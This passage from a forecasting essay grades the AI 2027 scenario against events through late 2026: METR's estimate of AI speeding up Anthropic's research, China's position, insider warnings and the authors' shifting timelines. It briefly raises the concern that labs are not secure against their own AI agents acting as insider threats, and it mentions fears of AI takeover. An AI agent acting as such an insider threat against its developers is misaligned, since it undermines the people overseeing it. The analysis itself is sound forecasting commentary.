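China is about as close to the frontier as it is in the story, where it trails by six months in mid-2026. In August the authors cited an estimate of about four months, based on an index that combines many tests, though they suspected that the true gap was larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They still thought the story's figure for China's share of AI computing power, 12%, was reasonable. But they saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies into one project, as it does in the story. Traders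 on Manifold had given such a merger a 9% chance.

The authors also doubted that American companies had reached the security level the story gives them by mid-2026. They argued that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, which may count as insider threats.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, which estimated on 5 November 2026 that AI at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and that events were therefore five months ahead of AI 2027.

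The size of that lead depends on how one converts METR's figure, which covers AI progress as a whole. The story's progress multiplier covers only algorithms, so an overall speedup of 1.7 needs a multiplier of 2.4 (1.7 is the average of 2.4 and 1). These are the results of the same rough conversion across METR's range:

| METR's estimate of the overall pace | Part due to AI | Equivalent multiplier | When OpenBrain reaches it |
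|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | About 1.2 | About 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 | About 1.7 | About 2.4 | Around January 2027 |
| 3 | About 2.5 | About 4 | March 2027 |

On this conversion, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic about two months ahead of the story, and the bottom of its range puts Anthropic months behind. In February the authors thought reality was far behind the story on this measure, but most of METR's range is now level with the story or ahead of it.

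According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's measure relies on well-specified tests, and AIs may be improving faster on those than on the rest of a researcher's job.

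The acceleration is easy to miss from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi explains that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the trend hasn't changed. The faster trend appears when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. This fits one of the story's less noticed predictions, that the public would judge AI by models its makers had already surpassed.

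OpenAI has reported a similar trend with less dramatic numbers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, it estimated that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast improvement, but in the story a superhuman coder is only four months away.

### Alarm came early

In AI 2027, the staff who know about the danger mostly keep quiet until a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo in October 2027. Employees at real AI companies began speaking out more than a year earlier. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

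After METR's report, the warnings became more specific. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine adds that such short timelines are still unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, and that many of their premises are contested. Nonprofits have also gone to court to stop the leading companies from building more advanced models, which nobody in the story tries before the committee votes.

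In August, the AI 2027 team said their biggest error was on public concern about AI, because the poll they were using had shown no increase at all. They wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader of Second Thoughts thought the story showed too little public anger. He argued that if AI took people's jobs as fast as it does in the story, voters in both parties would soon care about little except shutting down the labs.

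Early warnings from insiders matter for the forecast because much of the plot depends on secrecy. OpenBrain continues its work through the spring and summer of 2027 partly because very few people know what it has built. A government and public that have already heard from hundreds of insiders might intervene sooner, or they might get used to the warnings.

### How the authors' own dates moved

The story's dates have not changed, while the authors' forecasts moved years later and then earlier again. These are their median dates for three milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. It comes before the superhuman AI researcher, which comes before AGI.

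| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
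| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his dates later because of corrections to the timelines model, METR's trial with programmers, and early results from the model's replacement. In April 2026, Kokotajlo explained that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons and that coding agents had suddenly become far more useful and popular. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

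By August the team preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo put it at 2, thought the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

That leads to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. METR's study had found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

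METR's report on Anthropic then described a speedup so large that, even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, it had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. Lifland's new date for the AI researcher is more than two years earlier than his August date for an easier milestone.

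The team tried several methods, and most of the answers fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the methods use data from Anthropic and some start from METR's estimate. The team published quickly, warned that its modelling might contain errors, and had no firm explanation of why the earlier model had been so wrong.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI 2027 authors moved in the right direction but perhaps too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

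The dates in the table may not be fully comparable. Since August the authors have forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas some of their earlier dates may have allowed for governments or companies slowing it down. This difference makes the recent dates look somewhat earlier, but it can't explain a jump of more than two years in three months. Forecasts that change this much because of one report are a poor basis for confidence in any particular year, including 2027.

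### How the sceptics are doing

Lunt expects that AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers by the end of 2027. He also expects that it will not substantially speed up software projects and will take few jobs outside some specific fields. He put his own gain from AI at less than 25%. METR's early trials fitted that view well, but its report on Anthropic fits it badly. Lunt could answer that an AI company is not a typical place to write software.

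Another of Lunt's predictions already looks doubtful. He wrote that AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. By the summer of 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was proving dozens of esoteric theorems. A member of the AI 2027 team had replied to Lunt that he agreed with most of the list in his median case, including the part about breakthroughs.

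Other forecasters have also been too cautious this year. Planned Obsolescence made predictions in mid-January, and by early March its forecast for time horizons already looked too low. A prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to have failed by the summer, but the case turned out to be ambiguous.

Even with a good record up to 2026, the hardest part of AI 2027 is still untested. One reader of the blog Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories. In the first, things carry on much as before until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps from doing well on tests to doing most office work. He argued that getting the first right doesn't imply the second. The blog had suggested that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier don't disagree much about what happens before then. Lifland thought there would be evidence earlier,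 but that it would take care to interpret. METR's estimate is probably the first good example. It supports the idea of a feedback loop in AI research, which drives the second story, but it doesn't show that the loop will take AI from a speedup of 1.7 to superintelligence in a year.

### Which claims can anyone grade?

The predictions differ both in whether they can be checked and in where they appear on the page:

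| Claim | Where it appears | Can it be graded? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Footnote | Yes, after agreeing how many attempts to allow |
| OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion by early 2026 | Footnote | Yes, using the most valuable AI company |
| OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 | Panel | Early in 2027 |
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Narrative | On 31 December |
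| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 | Narrative | Only by estimate |
| AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches | Narrative | Too loose |
| People now see AI as "the next big thing" | Narrative | Too loose |
| China steals Agent-2 | Narrative | Due in February 2027 |
| The committee votes 6–4 | Narrative | Due in October 2027 |

Most of the numbers in the grading exercise come from the footnotes, the panel or the research papers. The narrative gives a few, such as the size of the protest and China's share of computing power, but its 2025 and 2026 chapters mostly describe moods and trends that a sympathetic reader could call correct under many different outcomes. Manifold traders gave the change in public mood a 65% chance and the claim about computer science degrees 48%, and whoever settles those bets will have to decide what the sentences mean. Someone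 who listens to the story without the graphics, as Frazier did on his run, misses most of the predictions the authors later graded themselves on.

The main text of the 2027 chapters, by contrast, is full of figures, including the multipliers, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and 300,000 of Agent-4. None of these is due yet, and most describe things that happen in secret inside one company. METR needed Anthropic's permission to make its estimate, and readers still can't see the evidence behind it. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but as Mother Jones points out, that access depends on the company's own policy. If a real company had an Agent-2 in January 2027, outsiders might not be able to check that prediction until long after the date had passed.
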